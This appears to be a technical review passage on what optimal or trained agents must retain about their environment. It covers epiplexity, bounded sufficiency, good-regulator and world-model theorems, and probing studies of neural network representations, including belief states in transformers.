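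In another experiment, networks learned from chess games written either with the moves first or with the final position first. Putting the final position first made the moves harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups of networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging who was ahead. Finzi and colleagues also estimated that web text has more epiplexity than chess games and far more than small photographs, where over 99 per cent of the information is unpredictable detail. They suggest this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely to other tasks.

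Finzi and colleagues themselves raise some of the objections to epiplexity. The simpler estimate relies on an argument that isn't rigorous, and it is usually several times larger than the other one, though the two tend to rank data sets similarly. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exist guarantees only that epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is very modest. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimate provides a training signal that takes little compute for each batch of data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) builds on the simpler estimate to get more practical ones for choosing training data.

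Epiplexity also doesn't always rise with computing power. A network trained on rule 54 with enough computing power could work through the 48 steps one at a time. This needs only a short program, so the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. An agent with less computing power had to learn more about the patterns because it couldn't run the step-by-step method.

The formal definition doesn't fully solve the problem of the built-in key either. It limits how long the best program can run and counts the bits of the key, but a 2,000-bit key is still worth including if the data set contains enough encrypted messages. Only the estimates account for the time needed to find a program, because they include the compute used in training.

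Epiplexity's main limitation for decisions is that it doesn't depend on any loss. It measures how much structure a model extracts, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) therefore examines how much of the structure in market data concerns a specific target. Finzi and colleagues mention a version of sufficiency that accounts for computing power only as possible future work.

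### Simulation within a time limit

Le Cam's deficiency is the error of the best random rule $K$ for simulating one experiment with another. It offers a more direct way to account for limits on computation. Akdemir's *Approximate Computation* does this by restricting $K$ to programs that finish within a fixed time limit.

In the encryption example, the unrestricted deficiency of the ciphertext relative to the original label is zero, because decryption recovers the label exactly. For someone who can't break the cipher, the deficiency is about 0.25, because their simulated outcomes must have nearly the same distribution in both states. They do best by drawing each of the four labels with equal probability.

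One direction of the randomization criterion still holds. If a program simulates $Q$ from $P$ with total variation error at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, applying any decision rule for $Q$ to the simulated outcomes changes its expected loss by at most $\varepsilon$, for losses between 0 and 1. The combined rule runs in polynomial time if the program and the decision rule both do and the simulated outcomes aren't too long. A fast simulation doesn't reduce the time the decision rule itself takes. The earlier proof of the converse finds a simulation rule as the equilibrium of a game, but it doesn't limit how long that rule takes to compute.

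To use this guarantee, one must supply a *certificate*, which consists of an actual program, a limit on its running time and a proven limit on its error in every state. It isn't enough to argue that a good program should exist, to measure the average error on a sample or to show good performance on one task. One way to prove that the total variation error is at most $\varepsilon$ is to show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulated distribution from the true one is at most $2\varepsilon^2$ nats in every state. Proving an error limit of 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats.

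The same program must also work for inputs of every size. A program for a single size could contain a table of all the answers, so finding a different accurate program for each size doesn't show that the problem is easy in general.

Requiring a small total variation error rules out many useful approximations. Suppose the target is the shortest route through a set of cities. Total variation distance counts every other route as completely wrong, so a program that always finds a route 1 per cent too long has the maximum error of 1. Akdemir concludes that such cases would need a less exact target or a narrower set of losses, and doesn't claim to have certified any practical solver.

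### Storing results and discarding unusable data

A bounded agent may therefore need more from a representation than sufficiency. Suppose an agent sees two large prime numbers and will later have one second to enter the smaller one into a lock. The product of the primes is sufficient because it has only one factorization, so it holds the same information as the primes. But no known method can factor a large enough product in time on an ordinary computer, so the agent should store the primes themselves. If it also needs the product, it can quickly multiply them.

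A bounded agent can also discard information that a sufficient statistic would have to keep. It loses nothing by dropping part of its data if, for every rule it can run on all the data, it can run a rule on the remaining data whose expected loss is no higher in any state. An agent that will never be able to decrypt a message can delete it with almost no loss. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) studies the related question of which parts of the data are irrelevant to every statistical procedure in a fixed collection. For example, someone who will only fit linear regressions by least squares can keep the number of observations, the average of each variable and the averages of all squares and pairwise products, and delete the individual observations.

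Whether it is safe to discard data depends on the rules available to the decision-maker staying the same. Someone who deletes an encrypted message can't read it if they later obtain the key. The same problem affects attempts to hide information from other people. Xu and colleagues trained representations of three data sets to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. The representations usually hid it well from that family, but other families could still extract it.

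## What optimal behaviour implies about an agent's internal model, 1970–2026

Engineers often model a system before they design a controller for it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that making a model is necessary, and concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Later theorems come closer to the title's claim by assuming more, such as a memory that stores as little as possible or success at many different tasks.

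### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the proof, a regulator observes the state $Y$ of a system and takes an action $a$. The state and action together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(Y,a)$. Conant and Ashby called regulation successful when the entropy of $Z$ is as low as possible, meaning the outcome is as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this chooses its action as a function of the state.

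Suppose the regulator, in some state, chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It can lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action whose outcome is at least as likely overall as the other, because making two probabilities more unequal reduces entropy. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby considered it unnecessarily complex to randomize among them, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same one.

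Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely, and a room stays comfortable if the regulator heats it on cold days, cools it on hot days and does nothing on mild days. If the regulator heats on only half of the cold days, the room is cold one day in six and the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day reduces the entropy to zero. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through an abstract example with the same numbers and stresses that the theorem requires only one fixed action for each state.

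A table with three entries, one for each kind of day, therefore counts as a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a device that outputs the state it receives would also count. Harwood adds that a regulator can ignore the state. If the room is so well insulated that it is always comfortable, a regulator that never does anything is optimal and as simple as possible. Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition of an internal model is far too permissive because it covers systems that don't use one.

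Low entropy doesn't make an outcome desirable either. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

An ordinary thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome it controls, and turns the heating on or off without observing the weather or estimating what caused a change. Conant and Ashby considered such control inferior because an error must occur before the regulator can correct it. They said their theorem covers this case too, but Wentworth points out that the theorem is then trivial.

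### When the regulator can't observe the state

Wentworth first extended the theorem to a regulator that sees only an observation $X$ and maximizes expected utility. The regulator can choose the best action for each observation separately, and that action depends on the observation only through the posterior. A regulator without unnecessary variation therefore takes the same action after any two observations with the same posterior, as if it calculated the posterior, discarded the observation and then chose.

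Wentworth left open whether the same holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. Such a regulator can't treat each observation separately. Suppose it can guarantee either of two outcomes after every observation. If it guarantees one after half of the observations and the other after the rest, the outcome is certain given each observation but has 1 bit of entropy overall.

Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result still holds. Suppose the regulator's behaviour after all other observations is fixed, and that after $x$ it takes action $a_1$ with probability $q$ and $a_2$ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then $qD_1 + (1-q)D_2$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the distributions it would produce by always taking $a_1$ or always taking $a_2$ after $x$. Entropy is strictly concave, so it is lowest at $q=0$ or $q=1$ unless $D_1$ and $D_2$ are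 equal. Taking different actions after two observations with the same posterior is like randomizing after a single observation, so it either raises the entropy or is unnecessary.

Harwood emphasizes that these theorems describe only how a regulator's actions depend on its inputs. Any internal mechanism that produces those actions is compatible with the theorems.

### A memory for tasks chosen later

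To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth added a memory and a second input:

1. The regulator receives data $X$ about the state.
2. It stores a memory $M = m(X)$ and loses access to the data.
3. It learns which task $G$ it faces. The task reveals nothing about the state.
4. It chooses an action using only $M$ and $G$.

Tasks *distinguish* two posteriors if, in at least one task that can occur, no action is optimal under both. Wentworth's theorem concerns tasks that distinguish every pair of different posteriors. A memory that allows optimal actions in all of them, while storing as little information as possible, must be equivalent to the posterior, meaning that $m(x) = m(x')$ exactly when $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same posterior.

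Suppose $x$ and $x'$ lead to different posteriors but the same memory. On a task that distinguishes them, the regulator behaves the same way in both cases, so its action is suboptimal in at least one. In an optimal regulator, each memory value must therefore correspond to only one posterior.

Now suppose that $x$ and $x'$ lead to the same posterior. The same actions are then optimal after both in every task, so the regulator loses nothing by merging all the memory values that belong to this posterior. Because $M$ is a function of the data, the information it holds about the data is its entropy, and merging values lowers the entropy. A memory with as little information as possible therefore has only one value for this posterior.

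The four-outcome example shows how the tasks do this. Suppose the regulator learns only after storing its memory which of three losses applies.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of $Y=1$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1-to-4 loss (threshold 0.2) | Don't act | Act | Act | Act |
| Zero-one loss (threshold 0.5) | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 4-to-1 loss (threshold 0.8) | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Act |

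The four columns of actions are all different, so the memory needs four values, or 2 bits. If the regulator learned the task before storing anything, it could store just the best action, which would take an average of 0.87 bits if the tasks are equally likely.

### What each assumption contributes

A regulator that is uncertain about its task must keep distinctions that may turn out not to matter. If it knew which loss it faced, it could keep only a summary sufficient for decisions under that loss. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, makes the related objection that an agent with one fixed utility function needs to model only that utility, not the environment. Q-learning, for example, works this way.

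Wentworth also assumed that there is only one optimal way to act across all the tasks. The regulator then acts identically after observations with the same posterior, though Wentworth explains that minimal memory can replace the assumption for this purpose. Uniqueness also matters when posteriors differ. If the table used the earlier 3-to-2 loss instead of zero-one loss, there would be a tie after $x_3$, and the regulator could merge $x_2$ and $x_3$. When there are ties, the tasks must therefore leave no common optimal action, as the definition above requires.

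Requiring minimal memory prevents the regulator from storing more than the posterior. If the data also include a fair coin toss, a regulator that remembers the toss acts just as well but uses 3 bits instead of 2. No set of tasks about the state can rule out storing the extra bit.

The first half of the proof is closely related to Blackwell's theorem. If a memory allows optimal actions in tasks that distinguish every pair of posteriors, the posterior is a function of the memory, so the memory is sufficient and loses no decision value in any other problem. The second half selects the minimal sufficient statistic, which Blackwell's theorem alone doesn't favour over the full data.

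The theorem also depends on exact optimality. If the 1-to-4 loss applies only once in 1,000 decisions, merging $x_1$ and $x_2$ saves half a bit and raises the average loss by 0.000125. An optimal regulator must still distinguish them, but a nearly optimal one doesn't have to.

Commenters on Wentworth's post discussed how the theorem might apply to a neural network, with the training data as $X$, the weights as $M$ and each new input setting the task. Wentworth thought this could work for most architectures but would need a careful set-up for each. One commenter noted that the training tasks might not distinguish every pair of posteriors, in which case the network would store only the distinctions that had mattered so far.

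Wentworth acknowledges that, even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't specify how the memory encodes information, so it could hold labels instead of probabilities. He also assumes that the regulator has a separate memory, so the theorem describes what that memory must contain but doesn't prove that a regulator must have one.

### Changing the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied how agents perform when changes in their environment shift the distribution of their data. They proved that if an agent's *regret* (how far its performance falls short of the best attainable) stays below a limit for a large set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and how strongly. For an optimal agent, the model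 is exact.

The direction of an influence matters when someone interferes with a variable. To predict rain from a barometer, an agent needs to know only that low readings and rain occur together. But if it learns that someone has moved the needle by hand, it should ignore the reading, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. If an agent predicts well in both situations, we can infer from its predictions that the weather influences the barometer and not the reverse.

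The point at which an optimal agent switches decisions can reveal how strongly one variable affects another. Suppose opening a valve wets a lawn with probability $p$, and the agent must predict whether the lawn will be wet, knowing that someone will dry it afterwards with probability $q$. The best prediction changes from "wet" to "dry" when $(1-q)p$ falls below one half. If an optimal agent switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ is 0.8. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* describes how the same reasoning extends from the direct causes of an agent's utility to the causes of those causes, and so on.

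### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

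They assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent sees, and at least two actions. They also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same over time and that the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

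The agent takes a history and a goal as input and returns one action, without randomizing. For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest attainable probability. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about the agent's training or architecture and don't require it to have consistent preferences.

One way to estimate $p = P(s' \mid s,a)$ is to give the agent a goal that involves taking action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times, returning to $s$ after each attempt. The agent can aim for at most $k$ arrivals in $s'$ or for more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The number of arrivals $X$ follows a binomial distribution, so the better choice depends on $p$. The table shows the choices for $p = 0.3$ and $n = 10$.

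| $k$ | Probability of at most $k$ | Probability of more than $k$ | Optimal choice | Allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than $k$ | More than $k$ |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than $k$ | Either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most $k$ | Either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most $k$ | At most $k$ |

An optimal agent first chooses "at most $k$" at $k=3$, so the estimate $k/n$ is 0.3. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ might first do so at $k=2$, 3 or 4, so the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4.

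In general, let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ at which the agent chooses "at most $k$". At $k^*-1$ it still chose "more than", which means that $P(X \ge k^*)$ is at least $1-\delta$ times $P(X < k^*)$. Since these two probabilities add up to 1,

$$P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

The choice at $k^*$ gives the same lower limit for $P(X \le k^*)$. The switching point therefore can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits the probability of values far from the mean,

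$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

A goal with $n$ attempts has depth $2n+1$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model. The agent's choices are the procedure's only data about the environment, so the information must come from the agent's policy.

The estimate improves with depth even for a poor agent. If $\delta = 0.99$, the agent may succeed only 1 per cent as often as the best policy, but with 10,000 attempts and $p = 0.3$, the error is still at most 0.046. The assumption is strong, however, because the agent must meet this standard for every value of $k, including those for which one of the two options is almost impossible. The guarantee also limits only the absolute error, so an agent can treat a sufficiently unlikely transition as impossible and still meet it.

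### Agents that only look one step ahead

The result doesn't extend to *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even a policy that is optimal for all such goals puts no limits on any transition probability. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the probabilities are. So for any value of a given transition probability, every myopic policy is optimal in some environment with that value.

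A myopic agent's choices can show which actions are more likely to reach a goal, but not how likely each one is. If an outsider knew that one action reached the goal with probability 0.25, the agent's preference for another action would show that its probability was at least 0.25. In the main theorem, repeated attempts make it possible to estimate these probabilities, because the probability of at most $k$ successes is a known function of $p$, the chance of success on each attempt.

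A policy for a single long-term goal also reveals little about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, there are $5^{20}$ ways to assign an action to each state, so a policy conveys at most roughly 46 bits about the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities.

### Experiments and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment of this size. Their agents first gathered experience by acting at random, then planned for whatever goal they received. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

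| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average. However, Richens and colleagues had built each agent to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it does not show that agents trained without an explicit model develop one. Increasing goal depth beyond about 50 did not make the recovered models more accurate, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

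The model also leaves out some causal information. If the state at each moment consists of the weather and a barometer reading, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever one causes the other. Someone who knows these probabilities can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which is the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

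Earlier work left open what an agent must learn when it can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such environments and proves that agents competent at fewer goals also contain enough information to recover a model. Behaviour can't always identify the hidden states. If two models predict the same observations after every sequence of actions, the same actions are optimal under both for any goal about observations, so behaviour on such goals can't distinguish them.

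### From a policy to what is inside the agent

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy here is a function from histories and goals to actions, and a lookup table can implement it. For the transition in the example above, the table would contain "more than" for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and "at most" for higher values. Anyone can infer from the table that $p$ is about 0.3, but no entry contains this number, and the agent never needs to calculate it.

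Limited memory makes such a table less plausible. To answer these questions for 100 attempts at each of 2,000 transitions, the table needs 200,000 entries. Storing only the 2,000 switching points would take much less space, and dividing a switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the probability. An agent that compresses its policy in this way has something close to an explicit representation. But this argument, like Wentworth's theorem, depends on an assumption about memory that doesn't follow from competence alone.

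An observer can also attribute beliefs to a system that has no separate model. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room comfortable has two settings, "on" and "off". Each setting has a set of conditions from which the thermostat will keep the room comfortable whatever happens next. If the present conditions are in the set for the current setting, the next conditions must be in the set for the next setting, or the thermostat could eventually fail. The observer can therefore describe each setting as a belief that conditions are in its set, and each change of setting as an update of that belief. This description fits every successful controller, so the observer can't use it to tell which controllers calculate anything about their environment.

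Richens and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable neural network agent must encode a world model in its *activations*, the internal values it computes for a given input, because these determine its actions. This is true of the activations for many goals taken together, but for any one goal they only have to determine the next action. One bit is enough to choose between at most three arrivals and more than three, so someone who examines the network during that choice may not find an estimate of $p$.

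## What trained neural networks retain, 2017–2026

Researchers can use the theorems in the previous section to infer an agent's model of its environment from its choices. They can also examine a neural network directly by recording the values each layer computes for a given input. Each layer is a representation of the input, so they can ask how much information it keeps and in what form.

### The dispute over compression

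Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that training drives a network's layers towards minimal sufficient statistics. They tracked each layer's mutual information with the input $X$ and with the label $Y$ during training. A layer is sufficient if it has as much information about the label as the input does, and minimal if it also has no more information about the input than this requires.

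Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with 12 binary inputs, so there were 4,096 equally likely input patterns, and identifying one takes 12 bits. The patterns fell into 64 groups, and all patterns in a group had the same label probabilities. A layer that kept only the group would therefore be sufficient, with at most 6 bits about the input. Each unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided this range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each unit's output fell into.

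Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. In the first, the layers quickly gained information about the label. In the second, which took up most of the training, the layers slowly lost information about the input. The researchers attributed this compression to random fluctuations in the training steps and believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit their training data.

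Dividing activations into intervals can make a layer appear to compress its input when it has lost no information. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the input is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2.

| Weight | Values of the unit | Intervals occupied | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.762, −0.462, 0.462, 0.762 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | −0.99999, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999 | 2 | 1 bit |

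The four exact values differ in both rows, so the unit always retains 2 bits of information about its input. But the larger weight pushes the values towards −1 and 1, where pairs of them share an interval. If weights grow during training, the estimate can fall for this reason alone.

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe and colleagues found compression in networks that used tanh, but generally not in networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Some networks also generalized well without compressing. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to each unit so that the true mutual information could change during training. They observed compression in some of these networks and traced it to examples of the same class clustering together.

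The interval method had therefore detected a real change in how the network arranges its examples, but this change was not a loss of information in the original noiseless networks. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby still claimed there were two phases in an abstract dated 2018, which *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints.

### Why an invertible layer is always sufficient

A layer is sufficient if it computes a different list of values for each of the 4,096 patterns, because someone who has the values can then work out the pattern.

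Even an untrained layer can be sufficient for every label that someone might later want to predict from the input. Drawing a tanh unit's weights at random from a continuous distribution almost certainly gives the unit a different exact value for each input pattern. Showing that a trained layer is sufficient therefore doesn't establish whether training contributed anything, or whether the network represents any quantity explicitly.

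Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby considered it an advantage that mutual information ignores invertible changes, because this lets one compare networks whose individual neurons encode different features. They also acknowledged that mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from an extremely complicated one, because it stays the same if one shuffles the input patterns arbitrarily. They proposed adding a little noise to the rule, so the label becomes less certain near the boundary between classes.

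Layers can also lose information when rectified linear units map different inputs to zero or when rounding merges nearby values. Even when a layer keeps all the information, training can change how easily later computations can use it. Usable information measures this for a chosen family of predictors.

### Probes, controls and interventions

Researchers usually test this with probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a layer's activations. Linear probes are popular because they only compute weighted sums, which limits how much they can compute on their own. A more powerful probe might succeed by calculating the variable from other information in the layer. For example, it could learn the exclusive-or of two bits from a layer that merely copies both bits.

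One check is the *control task*, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It trains the same kind of probe to predict random labels, such as an arbitrary category for each word in the vocabulary. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real ones, its success may come from memorizing examples. Another check is to probe a network whose weights are random, which shows how much of the variable a probe can read because it was already easy to find in the input.

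Probe results also depend on how one describes the variable. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of networks trained on the board game Othello. Probing for each piece's colour gives different results from probing for whether the piece belongs to the player about to move, although the two descriptions are equivalent once one knows whose turn it is.

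Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing the internal values that seem to encode it and observing the output. Suppose two machines have observed $x_4$ in the four-outcome example with the 4-to-1 loss. Both store the label "4" and the posterior 0.9. The first compares the posterior with the threshold of 0.8, while the second looks up the label in a table and doesn't use the posterior. A probe can read 0.9 from either machine, but changing the stored posterior to 0.7 makes only the first machine stop acting.

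In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues altered the values inside an Othello network that encoded the contents of a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network uses the encoding for the inputs tested, though the evidence is weaker if the change creates a combination of values that never occurs in normal operation. A change with no effect is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

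### What classifiers keep beyond the class

The theorem on minimal decision-sufficient representations implies that a network trained only to name the most likely label doesn't have to keep that label's probability. Sevetlidis tested whether trained networks discard it.

In the synthetic test, $S$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and $T$ is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If $S=+1$, the probability that $Y=1$ rises with $T$ from 0.55 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. If $S=-1$, it falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The best guess of $Y$ depends only on $S$, but reporting the probability also requires $T$.

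Sevetlidis first compared summaries chosen by hand. Keeping $S$ alone gives the lowest possible error rate, 0.25, but a log loss of 0.5623 nats, compared with 0.5038 for keeping both variables. Adding an irrelevant variable with seven values leaves the theoretical loss at 0.5038. But unnecessary information can worsen predictions when data are limited. A predictor that learned from 10,000 examples had a loss of 0.5073 with the irrelevant variable and 0.5043 without it, because it had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10.

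Sevetlidis then trained encoders on noisy continuous data in which $S$ was easy to detect and $T$ was harder. Some learned to predict the best guess and others the probability. Encoders of both kinds had either a narrow or a wide output layer. The table shows how accurately probes recovered each variable, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Encoder | $S$ | $T$ | $S$ and $T$ together |
|---|---|---|---|
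| Classification, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Classification, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Random weights, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |

Random guessing would recover $T$ with accuracy 0.2, so the probe found no information about $T$ in the narrow classification encoder. The wide one kept some, with accuracy 0.313, although its training task didn't require this. But the encoder with random weights reached 0.347, so the wide encoder's result is not evidence that classification training taught it to represent $T$. Some information about $T$ may simply have passed through from the input.

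The table also shows how a probe can miss information. A correct guess of $S$ and $T$ together is also a correct guess of $T$, so one can recover $T$ from the narrow probability encoder with at least 0.477 accuracy. The probe trained on $T$ alone reached only 0.276. A likely reason is that a high $T$ corresponds to a probability near 1 when $S=+1$ and near 0 when $S=-1$. If the encoder arranges its outputs by probability, each value of $T$ appears in two separate places, which a simple probe can't easily combine.

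Sevetlidis ran a test on real photographs of 277 species, from 106 genera and 40 families, in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations. The encoders started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and were trained further to identify the family, genus or species. The wide encoders produced 512 numbers for each image and the narrow ones 64. Linear probes then predicted the family and the species from these numbers.

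| Encoder | Family accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on families, narrow | 0.823 | 0.315 |
| Trained on families, wide | 0.789 | 0.429 |
| Trained on species, narrow | 0.769 | 0.515 |
| Trained on species, wide | 0.781 | 0.542 |
| ImageNet training only | 0.746 | 0.462 |
| Random weights | 0.203 | 0.049 |

Someone who knew only the family could name the right species 14 per cent of the time, since each species has the same number of test images. Both family-trained encoders therefore kept information that their task didn't require. In the control with shuffled species labels, accuracy was about 0.3 per cent, close to random guessing, so the probes weren't relying on a flaw in the test.

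Here the random encoder did poorly, so most of the readable information about species came from training. It probably came from the earlier training on ImageNet, because species could already be read from that network with an accuracy of 0.462. Training on families lowered this accuracy slightly in the wide encoder and much more in the narrow one. A network's representation can reflect earlier tasks as well as how much room the network has to keep what it no longer needs.

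### Belief states in transformers

Next-token prediction is more demanding than classification. A *token* is one symbol in a sequence, such as a word or part of a word, and language models usually train by predicting each token from those before it. Training minimizes log loss, so the best prediction is the full probability distribution of the next token. If a hidden process generates the sequence, two different belief states about that process can lead to the same prediction.

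*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three comes next. The table below shows what the observer can infer from two tokens.

| Tokens seen | Belief about what comes next | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the one after is 0 |
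|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random digit | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose two histories lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A system that remembers only its next-token prediction would treat them alike and then do worse one step later. That prediction is not an information state, because its current value isn't enough to predict its next value. A recurrent network processes each token only once, so it must keep the two histories distinct in its state to predict as well as possible.

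The argument is less clear for a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, because it can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore tested whether transformers represent belief states. They examined the *residual stream*, a list of values at each position in the sequence that every layer reads and adds to.

The first process Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that different histories produce form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences from this process, then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 values in its final residual stream, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal.

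A regression on 64 values might find patterns by chance, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's structure alone didn't produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

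The second process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the transformer's representation. The true distances between the beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), while the distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31 per cent. The transformer therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token alone.

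For this process, the regression recovered the complete pattern only when it used the values from all layers together. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, while other layers keep them for use at later positions.

Training tends to produce this linear form, but good prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand in 2024, which predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Keenan Pepper found the linear form in recurrent networks, also in 2024.

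Shai and colleagues didn't change the represented beliefs to see whether the predictions changed, so they haven't shown that the transformers use these representations to update beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also tested only tiny processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three distinct tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version. These experiments don't show which distinctions it would keep.

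### What networks rely on when they learn a new task

Vafa and colleagues were sceptical of inferring a world model from a network's internal values, because several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same network. They instead studied how a trained network learns something new from a few examples. If the network organizes its inputs by the true state of the world, it should generalize from those examples to other inputs with the same state.

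Their *inductive bias probe* starts by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1. The network trains briefly on some labelled inputs and then predicts the labels of others. Let $\hat m(x)$ be its prediction for input $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the true state. After repeating this with many random labellings, one estimates two probabilities:

$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

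The first measure is high if the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and the second is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer does perfectly on the first but fails on the second.

They applied this to networks trained on millions of Othello games, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Each test used 100 labelled examples. The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which the networks learned from many games to identify which colour had more pieces.

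| Network | Same board treated alike | Different boards told apart | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent network, trained on games | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |
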